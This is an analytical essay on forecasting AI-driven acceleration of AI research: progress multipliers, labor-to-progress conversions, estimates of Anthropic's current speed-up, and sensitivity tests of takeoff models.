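Once forecasters know how much labor the AI researchers supply, they still have to work out how much that labor speeds up research. They usually state the speedup as a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster research goes with AI help than without it. Kokotajlo and Lifland define it by imagining two versions of a leading lab. Staff in the first version use AI however they like. Staff in the second can still experiment on AI models and train models on AI-generated text, but they can't use AI to choose, write or run the research. Neither lab can add much training compute. If the second lab needs five weeks to make the algorithmic progress that the first makes in one, the multiplier is 5.

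People often confuse the multiplier with uplift, with growth in labor, or with the speed of AI progress as a whole. If AI gives every researcher a 1.43-fold uplift and α is 0.5, software progress goes only 1.2 times as fast. Growth in labor also includes hiring, which the multiplier leaves out. Suppose a lab doubles its staff in a year while AI doubles each person's output. At λ = 0.6, its labor triples. But the lab would have hired those people anyway, so only the doubling from AI counts, and with α still at 0.5 the multiplier is 1.4.

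AI progress also comes from training models with more computing power. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats capability as training compute multiplied by how efficiently software uses it. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add, so a lab that speeds up only its software progress speeds up only part of overall progress.

### From labor to overall progress

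The conversion takes two steps:

software multiplier = (labor with AI / labor without AI)^α

overall speed-up = (software share × software multiplier) + (1 − software share)

The software share is the fraction of recent AI progress that came from better software. Suppose AI gives a lab four times the labor. With α = 0.5, software progress goes twice as fast. If the software share is half and training compute keeps growing as before, overall progress goes 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 = 1.5 times as fast. The example lab has 231 times its original labor, so its software progress goes 15 times as fast and its overall progress 8 times as fast.

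| | Labor | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers with 1.43-fold uplift | 1.43 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Fourfold gain in labor | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Example lab | 231 | 15 | 8 |

Other reasonable constants give noticeably different answers. Redwood Research uses an α of 0.55 and a software share of two-thirds, so a fourfold gain in labor speeds up overall progress about 1.75-fold. It also considers α values of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would give speedups of about 1.3-fold and 2.1-fold.

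Estimates differ more on how much labor it would take to double overall progress. With the constants used for the example lab, it would take 9 times as much. Redwood Research gets 5.3 and thinks the AI Futures Model implies about 8. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, and the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that uplift, or about 40-fold. That corresponds to an α of 0.25 to 0.3, depending on the software share. This is believable for a lab short of chips, but Anthropic may have meant something looser by uplift, in which case its 40 isn't comparable with the other figures.

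### AI 2027's multipliers

Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast for AI 2027 attaches a multiplier to each of four milestones. All of them refer to software progress alone.

| Milestone | Meaning | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | matches the best coder, but faster and in many copies | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | does the same for the whole job of research | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | far better than the best human researcher | 250 |
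| Artificial superintelligence | far better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland got the 5 by multiplying their guesses about how a lab with near-instant coding would get more out of its chips. For the superhuman AI researcher, they included further factors, such as 2 to 8 for better judgment from having many copies consider each decision, and 1.5 to 5 for the copies' greater ability. They rejected the resulting 417 because it felt too high, which is an awkward reason to drop a method they had just used to get the 5.

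They based the 25 on two other calculations. One combines their factors for speed (7), extra copies (3), top ability (2.5) and lack of variety, and gives 26, with a 90% interval of 8 to 139. The other takes the average answer of 5 from the interviews with five AI researchers, doubles it and multiplies by the same 2.5, which gives about 25. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both calculations take the 2.5 from one survey of eight friends.

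The example lab's multiplier is similar, at 21 or 29, if copies of its best researcher are worth the lower estimate of 1.9 times the average.

The last two figures are extrapolations that can't be tested against data about people. To get from 25 to 250, Kokotajlo and Lifland applied their survey's 3.25-fold gain from better experiment selection twice, which gives a factor of about 10. They then multiplied by 8 for superintelligence.

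Dividing the time people alone would need by the progress multiplier gives the calendar time. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that people alone would need about four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. If the multiplier rises exponentially from 5 to 25 over that period, it averages about 12, so the four years shrink to about four months. Halving both the starting and ending multipliers would double that to about eight months.

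### What five researchers expected

One of those calculations uses interviews from March 2024. Forethought told the researchers that compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and that the company would have separate chips to run the copies. Forethought then asked them how long several years of normal progress would take.

| Researcher | Normal progress | Time needed in the scenario | Speed-up |
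|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 |
| 1 | 30 years | 10 years | 3 |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years | about 4 months | 10 |
| 4 | 10 years | 3 to 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | 3 |
| 5 | 10 years | 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10 |

The researchers also disagreed about whether the speed-up would grow or shrink over time. Researchers 1 and 5 expected a bigger speed-up over longer periods, while researcher 4 expected a burst followed by much slower gains. One of the five thought improvements to algorithms would bring diminishing returns without more computing power. Another expected a new approach as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to open up new work.

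The question was about overall progress, so the geometric mean of 5 can be compared with the example lab's 8. The interviewed researchers therefore expected a somewhat smaller speed-up than the formula gives, even though Forethought found them through its own contacts and thinks they represent people who expect fairly fast progress. If software is half of all progress, an overall speed-up of 5 means a software multiplier of 9. Kokotajlo and Lifland double the 5 to get 10, a shortcut that works for large numbers.

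### The three companies again

Greenblatt and Lifland's estimate of about 20 comes from comparing SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp, which all get the same total computing power. NormalCorp has 10 million H100s for a year, SlowCorp has about 500 million for a week, and AutomatedCorp has 200,000 for 50 years. The method doesn't use a production function, but it assumes that research speeds up about as much from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp as from SlowCorp to NormalCorp.

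The formula used for the example lab gives a similar figure. If researchers are 50 times as fast and 50 times as numerous, with the pessimistic exponent of 0.3 applied to their number, the lab has 162 times the labor and a multiplier of 13. If world-class ability is worth a factor of 1.9, the multiplier rises to between 18 and 24.

Greenblatt and Lifland look for reasons why the two jumps might differ. More thought is worthless once a company has found the best experiments to run, but nobody knows how close today's labs are to that point. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who have the same chips as we do but think 50 times more slowly and have only median researchers. To the aliens, NormalCorp would look much as AutomatedCorp looks to us. A general argument that extra labor stops helping at a company's current level would have convinced the aliens too, and they would have been wrong.

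A lab might also be near a balance point, because it divides its budget between staff and chips until neither is the better buy. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this matters much. Research compute has grown more than 10 million-fold since 2012 without research stalling for lack of people, and a lab can't hire employees who are much faster or better, no matter how much it pays.

Critics reply that the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning training runs close in size to those of the best models, should be held fixed instead of total computing power. These experiments need more computing power as models grow, so a lab with ten times the chips may be able to run no more of them than before. Whitfill and Wu's estimate using this count fits a case where labor and experiments work like left and right shoes. Someone with equal numbers of each has fewer pairs after losing left shoes, but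 no more pairs after gaining extra ones. In the same way, SlowCorp could be ten times slower than NormalCorp while AutomatedCorp was hardly faster.

The strength of this reply depends on how much a lab can learn from small runs. One of Forethought's interviewees noted that training with human feedback may not improve GPT-2 even though it works on GPT-4. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that some methods help mainly in large models and that this slows progress once training compute stops growing. He expects the slowdown to be small, based on his guess about how companies measure their progress, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

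SlowCorp may also be a misleading comparison because research methods suit labs' current mix of people and chips. A SlowCorp that had always had too few people would have automated much of its testing and designed training runs to finish in a day. It would lose less than a SlowCorp created overnight, and by the same symmetry argument AutomatedCorp would gain less, so a multiplier of 10 is as easy to defend as 20.

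### Estimates of today's multiplier

Around the end of 2024, Lifland and his coauthors asked four researchers at frontier companies how much AI was speeding up their whole company. They answered about 1.1 to 1.2 times. At least two respondents seem to have confused labor with progress, and AI 2027 used a lower figure of 1.05 for December 2024. It forecast 1.13 by April 2025 and 1.3 by the end of that year.

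Redwood Research's April 2026 guess of 1.55 for the labor multiplier implies, under Redwood's own constants, that software progress was 1.3 times as fast and overall progress 1.2 times as fast. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

The most detailed estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025 on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since then as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI causes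 about 80% of the current acceleration.

The figure depends heavily on how it is estimated. Lorica notes that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this estimate may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Cotra, the redactions included the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI.

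According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic stated in its public August report that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace. The private version had a central estimate just below 2, close to the 1.97 METR calculated from one of its indicators. These figures matter because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of overall progress as a threshold if AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

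Cotra works backwards from progress to labor. If AI has doubled overall progress, software must be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast, depending on software's share of progress. She widens this range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty, then squares it to undo an α of 0.5, which gives 4 to 9 times the labor. Because faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, she raises her guess to about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. Both figures are far above the uplift of 1.3 to 2.5 that studies of early 2026 support, and better models may not explain the whole gap. If METR's true figure is 1.4 and AI causes 80% of the acceleration, the same arithmetic gives only 2.7 times the labor.

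### The November 2026 update

AI Futures Project changed its forecasts five days after METR's report. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had extrapolated coding uplift in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They first subtracted 1, because an uplift of 1 means no effect. They then estimated how long the remainder took to double and extended the trend to the level they expected from AI that could replace a company's programmers. At that time Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

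By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, had concluded from METR's figures that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. This multiplier is 1 plus 80% of an increase of 0.9, which gives 1.72 before rounding. This speed-up put the real world five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

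They then forecast the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of labor uplift exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
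| Keep only the model's simulations that reach 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All the authors now expect the milestone in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The February date deserves the least weight because it comes from the few simulations that happened to come out right in a model now known to be wrong. Lifland and colleagues found that also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 moves the date later, and they haven't settled why the model failed. The straight-line forecast is more robust because it doesn't require research to speed up further. But it does depend on Anthropic's recent pace, so any doubt about METR's 1.9 also applies to that date.

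### When one number misleads

A lab's multiplier depends on how many people it employed before automation, as well as on its AI. If the example lab had employed 500 people instead of 1,000, the same 30,000 copies would give it a multiplier of 19 instead of 15. A lab could therefore raise its multiplier by firing staff. Kokotajlo and Lifland prevent this by comparing every company with a fixed projection of the leading company's staff and compute.

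The baseline must also specify which AI tools the imaginary lab may use. AI 2027's survey, website and forecast used different cutoff years for these tools, which could matter a lot when the multiplier is only 1.05. News reports often use a lab's own earlier pace as the baseline. AP (2026) wrote that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. But a lab can double its pace for reasons other than AI, and the earlier pace already included some AI help.

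At the high end of the scale, comparing progress with AI to progress by people alone stops making sense. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that AI will eventually make discoveries that people alone would never have made, and the multiplier for those discoveries is infinite. A multiplier in the thousands is partly an average over such cases.

A lab with a multiplier of 15 also won't necessarily make 15 years of progress every year, because new ideas get harder to find. Suppose the number and ability of the example lab's copies stay fixed. With Davidson and Houlden's β of 0.25, the lab would be progressing at only 2.7 times today's pace after ten doublings of software efficiency. Its multiplier would still be 15, because a lab without AI would find the remaining ideas just as hard. A single jump in labor therefore speeds up progress temporarily, and the lab can sustain the new pace only if its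 labor or compute keeps growing.

Some of the acceleration at Anthropic may be a one-off gain from sources other than AI labor. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks part of it came from progress getting easier, for example through reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. METR also thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. A forecaster who credits all of the gain to AI labor would overestimate how much the next improvement in AI will speed up research.

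The sharpest dispute is over which input caused the acceleration. Davidson argues that a doubling of speed from extra labor rules out the strictest views of the compute bottleneck, though a bottleneck could still appear later. But the extra speed may not have come from labor alone. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a lab whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but training compute is different from experiment compute. Once Tadepalli allows for more experiment compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half, and the speed-up due to AI falls from 1.7 to less than 1.45.

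Suppose a lab's labor and experiment compute both triple relative to their old trends. With Redwood Research's exponents, software progress becomes three times as fast. Labor alone would make it 1.8 times as fast, and compute alone 1.6 times. If AI made the extra compute worth buying, someone could fairly credit AI with the whole gain. But a lab with the same AI that couldn't get the extra chips would progress only 1.8 times as fast.

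## Testing how far forecasts depend on the conversion

A progress multiplier describes research only just after the AI researchers start work. A forecast also has to cover later progress, as better software makes the AI researchers more productive and the remaining ideas get harder to find. The labor conversion affects both the starting pace and the strength of this feedback. A forecaster can measure these effects by changing only the conversion in a published model.

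### Whether progress speeds up or slows down

The returns parameter, r, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Cumulative means added up over time, so 200 people working for a year supply twice as much as 100 people. Once AI does all the research, better software supplies more research input. If r is above 1, each doubling of input brings more than one doubling of software, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows down. In the notation used here:

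r = λα/β

The central values in Davidson and Houlden give r = 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 1.2. Each doubling of software has the same effect as doubling the number of copies, which multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.3, but ideas also become harder to find, which divides it by 2^0.25. The next doubling therefore takes about 3% less time, so progress barely accelerates.

The 1.2 comes from history and a series of adjustments. In computer vision, training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers.

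| Step | r |
|---|---|
| Estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Count better models as extra copies | 2.8 |
| Add gains made after initial training, such as fine-tuning | 4 |
| Stop the growth of experiment compute | 3 |
| Stop the growth in the scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Let returns worsen as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

Only the second step converts ability into labor. It uses Davidson and Houlden's compromise estimate that each doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings of copies. Their lower estimate of 1.7 doublings gives an r of 1.0, at which progress neither speeds up nor slows down, and their higher estimate of 2.5 gives an r of 1.5. If a doubling of efficiency were worth only one doubling of copies, r would be 0.6.

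Davidson and Houlden check the conversion by estimating r from running costs alone, without crediting better AI models, and get 1 to 2, which they consider consistent with 1.2. But this estimate leaves out the last three reductions in the table, which would lower it to between 0.3 and 0.6. The case for acceleration in their model therefore depends heavily on how much labor a better AI model is worth.

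### How the starting pace affects the forecast

Davidson and Houlden draw the initial speed-up from a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, and r from a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They also assume that software can improve by another 6 to 16 factors of ten before it reaches its limits, which they describe as a massive uncertainty. They hold compute fixed. At least three years of AI progress happen within one year in about 60% of their simulations, and within four months in about 40%. At least ten years of progress happen within one year in about 20% of simulations, and within four months in about 10%.

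These are years of overall progress at the recent rate. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software, so achieving three years of overall progress from software alone takes six years' worth of software improvement. At their assumed recent rate of one software doubling every three months, that is 24 doublings.

At the median values, and ignoring the limits on software, the 24 doublings would take 6.2 months. The time is inversely proportional to the initial speed-up, so it is 25 months at a speed-up of 2 and 1.6 months at 32. Raising only the value of better models, from 1.7 to 2.5 doublings of copies, shortens the time from 8.7 months to 3.9. The time falls to 2.6 months if r is 3.6 and rises to about 150 years if r is 0.4. The initial speed-up hardly matters unless progress can sustain itself.

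The three-month doubling time also depends on the conversion. Davidson and Houlden estimate that training efficiency doubles every six months, then halve that to three because each doubling of efficiency is worth two doublings of the number of copies. Using the conversion in both r and the doubling time isn't double counting, because the two use the same unit. A forecaster who lowers the value of better models has to change both, as the calculations of 8.7 and 3.9 months above do.

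### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Tadepalli avoids putting a value on better models by setting two conditions for acceleration. Efficiency (output per unit of inference compute) and capability (the share of tasks AI can do) must both grow faster than ideas get harder to find.

Tadepalli's efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labor. These rates are 0.92 and 0.86 a year in natural logarithms, so the return is 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07. The capability return is 3.45. In simulations that draw every input from a range, the efficiency condition holds in 56% of draws, the capability condition in 85%, and both in 49%. The efficiency return is the lower of the two in 80% of draws. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an acceleration, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence.

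Output per unit of compute is the main source of uncertainty because its central return is close to 1 and estimates of its growth vary widely. Acceleration happens in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth, and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. One of the four estimates in his pool is only 0.09 a year because it excludes improvements that work mainly in large models. Dropping that estimate and splitting its weight between the other two training estimates would raise the return from 1.07 to 1.24.

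The central estimate also depends on how research input is defined. Tadepalli divides by the growth of human staff. He considers an alternative that also counts experiment compute, which raises the growth of inputs to 1.15 a year and lowers the efficiency return to 0.8. That change alone moves the central estimate across the threshold.

The parallelization exponent, λ, doesn't appear in either ratio. Past growth in efficiency already reflects whatever duplication occurred as labs added staff. A forecaster can therefore use this method without knowing λ, as long as AI researchers duplicate one another's work about as much as people did. λ still affects how fast the acceleration would be.

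### What one more point of capability has to add

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's partly automated research has crossed the threshold. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × growth in research effort per point × points gained from better algorithms > 1

Points are measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The return to research is 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The last term is 6.5, because a 2.7-fold rise in training compute comes with 6.5 more points, assuming better algorithms help as much as extra compute. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point above Opus 4.7, so to meet this threshold, adopting it would have had to raise research productivity by about 15%.

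Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, and Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model available when Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025. Dividing ln 4 by 16 gives a gain of about 9% per point. A doubling of algorithmic efficiency, worth 4.5 points, would then raise research effort by 48%, but a self-sustaining acceleration requires research effort to double. Meeting that threshold would have required an almost twelvefold gain over the 16 points.

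Several of the assumptions can be tested one at a time:

| Assumption changed | Needed per point | Implied per point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| True uplift is 2, not 4 | 15% | 4% |
| Labor is 40% of research effort | 15% | 3.5% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 18% | 9% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |

An acceleration is less likely if the true uplift is smaller, or if labor is counted as only part of research effort. But Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate, covering the whole process of building a model, in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. At that rate, the 9% is enough to reach the threshold. The conclusion that AI research is below the threshold therefore depends as much on measuring growth in algorithmic efficiency as on measuring labor.

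The 9% is also an average over a period when AI went from barely helping to helping a lot. Lifland and colleagues provide data for a more recent test. Uplift in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, while the index was rising by about 15 points a year, which implies 13% per point. But Claude Mythos Preview, the model in the last survey, was ahead of the usual trend, so staff had gained more points than seven months would normally bring. Lifland and colleagues correct for this by counting the seven months as about twelve and a half, which lowers the result to 7%. The survey data therefore don't show that the return per point has risen above the 9% average.

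Anthropic's staff now informally report a twelvefold gain, which would just meet the threshold if scores had risen by 16 points. But they are using newer models with higher scores, so the gain is spread over more points. If scores had risen by 25 points, for example, a twelvefold gain would be 10% per point, which is below the threshold.

These results are consistent with Davidson and Houlden's r of 1.2 because their model starts after AI has taken over all the research, when doubling the software doubles the labor. Today people still do part of the work, so the same improvement adds less labor. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return per point to keep rising as AI takes on more of the work.

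### Small differences in taste

In the AI Futures Model, research taste affects the length of takeoff more than coding labor does. Takeoff here means the time from AI that can do all of a company's coding to superintelligence. Its length depends most on the taste slope, which is how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. The ratio of top to median human taste and the taste AI already has when it automates coding also matter.

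The most important labor assumptions are how much research slows down with a tenth of the experiment compute and how fast it could go with unlimited coding labor. The 90% range for the second is 2 to 201 times the normal pace.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that better taste alone makes progress accelerate in 38% of simulations. With the median values, each doubling of AI's effect on research would take 20% longer than the last if only taste improved. The median isn't far from the threshold, so modest changes in taste can reverse the result. By August 2026 the model's three developers had different values for the slope and the ratio. The last column applies them to the December 2025 formula, assuming that the slope was then 2.1 and that nothing else changed.

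| | Taste slope | Top / median taste | Time for each successive doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 20% longer |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 7% longer |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4 | 11% shorter |

The developers' disagreement about taste is small, and the evidence for any of these numbers is too imprecise to settle it, but it determines whether taste alone can sustain an acceleration. Lifland and colleagues also began simulating the time needed to train each new model, which slowed takeoff somewhat. Davidson and Houlden had found that retraining made almost no difference to their own results.

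The change from the AI 2027 model to its successor shows how much the conversion can shift a forecast date. With median settings, the forecast for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from assuming that AI had less effect on research before it could do all the coding, partly because the old model had left out diminishing returns. Another year came from including experiment compute. The other two came from slower projected growth in compute and staff, and from updated parameters, mostly for how fast AI's abilities were improving.

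### When labor's share hardly matters

METR's simpler model, published in February 2026, leaves out research taste and full automation, but its median forecast is still that AI will automate 99% of AI research and development in 2032.

That date depends most on β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, and on how much better software has to get before AI can take over more tasks. Labor's share of the exponents has little effect because compute grows quickly in the model, along with labor. If labor and compute both grow tenfold, the pace of progress rises by the same amount however the formula divides the exponents between them.

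In the example lab, by contrast, experiment compute stays fixed, so halving α from 0.5 to 0.25 cuts the speed-up from 15 to 3.9. A forecaster should therefore find out what happens to compute in a model before spending much time on α.

METR built the simpler model partly because one setting in the AI Futures Model had too much influence. The setting determines whether each doubling of AI's time horizon gets easier or harder, and changing it could move the predicted arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Refining the labor conversion would not have removed that uncertainty.

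### Changing one choice at a time

A forecaster can run the same kind of test by starting with a complete estimate and choosing one result to track. The next table tracks how long the example lab needs to make three years of AI progress. The times are somewhat too short because they come from Davidson and Houlden's formula without their limits on software. In every row except the last, r is 1.2.

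| Choice changed | Initial speed-up | Time for three years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 3.3 months |
| λ is 0.3 | 9 | 6.5 months |
| λ is 0.75 | 20 | 2.3 months |
| α is 0.25 | 3.9 | 15 months |
| α is 0.55 | 20 | 2.4 months |
| Fast copies cost extra, with 180,000 H100s | 11 | 4.4 months |
| Copies are 1.9 times as able, counted as labor | 21 | 2.4 months |
| The same ability, counted as more valuable experiments | 29 | 1.7 months |
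| People review all the work | 2 | about 40 years |

The last row changes both the starting pace and how the pace changes over time. If 1,000 reviewers limit the lab to four times its original labor, better software adds no more labor, and each doubling takes longer than the one before. Forecasters should check whether anything in the lab stops extra AI labor from turning into extra research before they refine the other numbers.

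Changing one assumption can require changing more than one parameter. If λ falls to 0.3 and β stays at 0.25, r falls to 0.6 and the three years of progress take 20 months instead of 6.5. But historical data mostly show the ratio of the exponents, so evidence for a lower λ is also evidence for a lower β. Davidson and Houlden therefore hold r fixed when they vary the discount for parallel labor.

After changing one value at a time, the forecaster should vary all the values together by drawing many combinations from their ranges. Central values alone can mislead. Both of Tadepalli's central returns are above 1, which suggests an acceleration, but both returns are above 1 in just under half of his draws. Setting every value to its worst case is also a poor guide, because the choices are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

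Assumptions that share a cause should vary together. In the AI Futures Model, fast improvement in coding tends to go with fast improvement in research taste. Feedback from taste is at least as strong as AI 2027 assumed in 17% of all simulations, but in 35% of those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. Sampling the two independently would miss this link and make an early, fast takeoff look less likely than the model's assumptions imply.

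### Counting the same gain twice

Suppose a new model needs half as many tokens to do the same work. The example lab can either run its 30,000 copies twice as fast or run 60,000 copies at the old speed. A forecaster who updates the count and the speed separately might enter 60,000 copies at twice the speed, which counts the gain twice. Doubling the speed alone raises the pace of progress 1.41-fold, while doubling both raises it 1.74-fold.

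Converting the workforce back into tokens reveals the mistake behind 1.74, which looks plausible on its own. At 13 tokens per human-second, 30,000 copies running at 30 times human speed generate 11.7 million tokens a second. The new model uses only 6.5 tokens per human-second, but 60,000 copies at 60 times human speed would still generate 23.4 million tokens a second, twice what the chips produce.

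Working hours can cause the same problem. If the 30-fold speed already includes working around the clock, multiplying by three for longer hours counts them twice. This raises the lab's labor from 231 to 693 times the original, and its speed-up from 15 to 26.

Counting gains in ability twice can change a forecast's conclusion. Davidson and Houlden double their efficiency return to account for better models. If someone did the same to Tadepalli's return of 1.07, his efficiency condition would hold in about 96% of draws, and both of his conditions would hold in more than 80%, up from 49%. Some increase would be justified, because Tadepalli counts better work on tasks AI can already do as efficiency. But his capability condition already includes the new tasks a better model can do, so the full doubling counts those twice.

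A similar mistake could push Cunningham and colleagues' estimate over the threshold. Adding the 9% per point from Jaffe and Sherburn's test of research taste to the 9% from the staff survey gives 18%, above the required 15%. But staff who reported a fourfold gain probably included help with choosing experiments, so the two figures can be added only to the extent that the survey responses left this help out.

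A forecaster can check for double counting by listing every input that changes when a better model becomes available and noting what each change represents. If two entries describe the same saved hour or avoided experiment, the forecaster has to remove one.

A forecaster can also count twice the help a lab already gets from AI. The example lab's speed-up of 15 is relative to research by people alone. If AI has already made a lab's overall progress 1.7 times as fast, and software accounts for half of normal progress, its software is already improving at 2.4 times the human-only pace. Full automation would then raise the current pace about sixfold. Multiplying the current pace by 15 would wrongly give 36 times the human-only pace.
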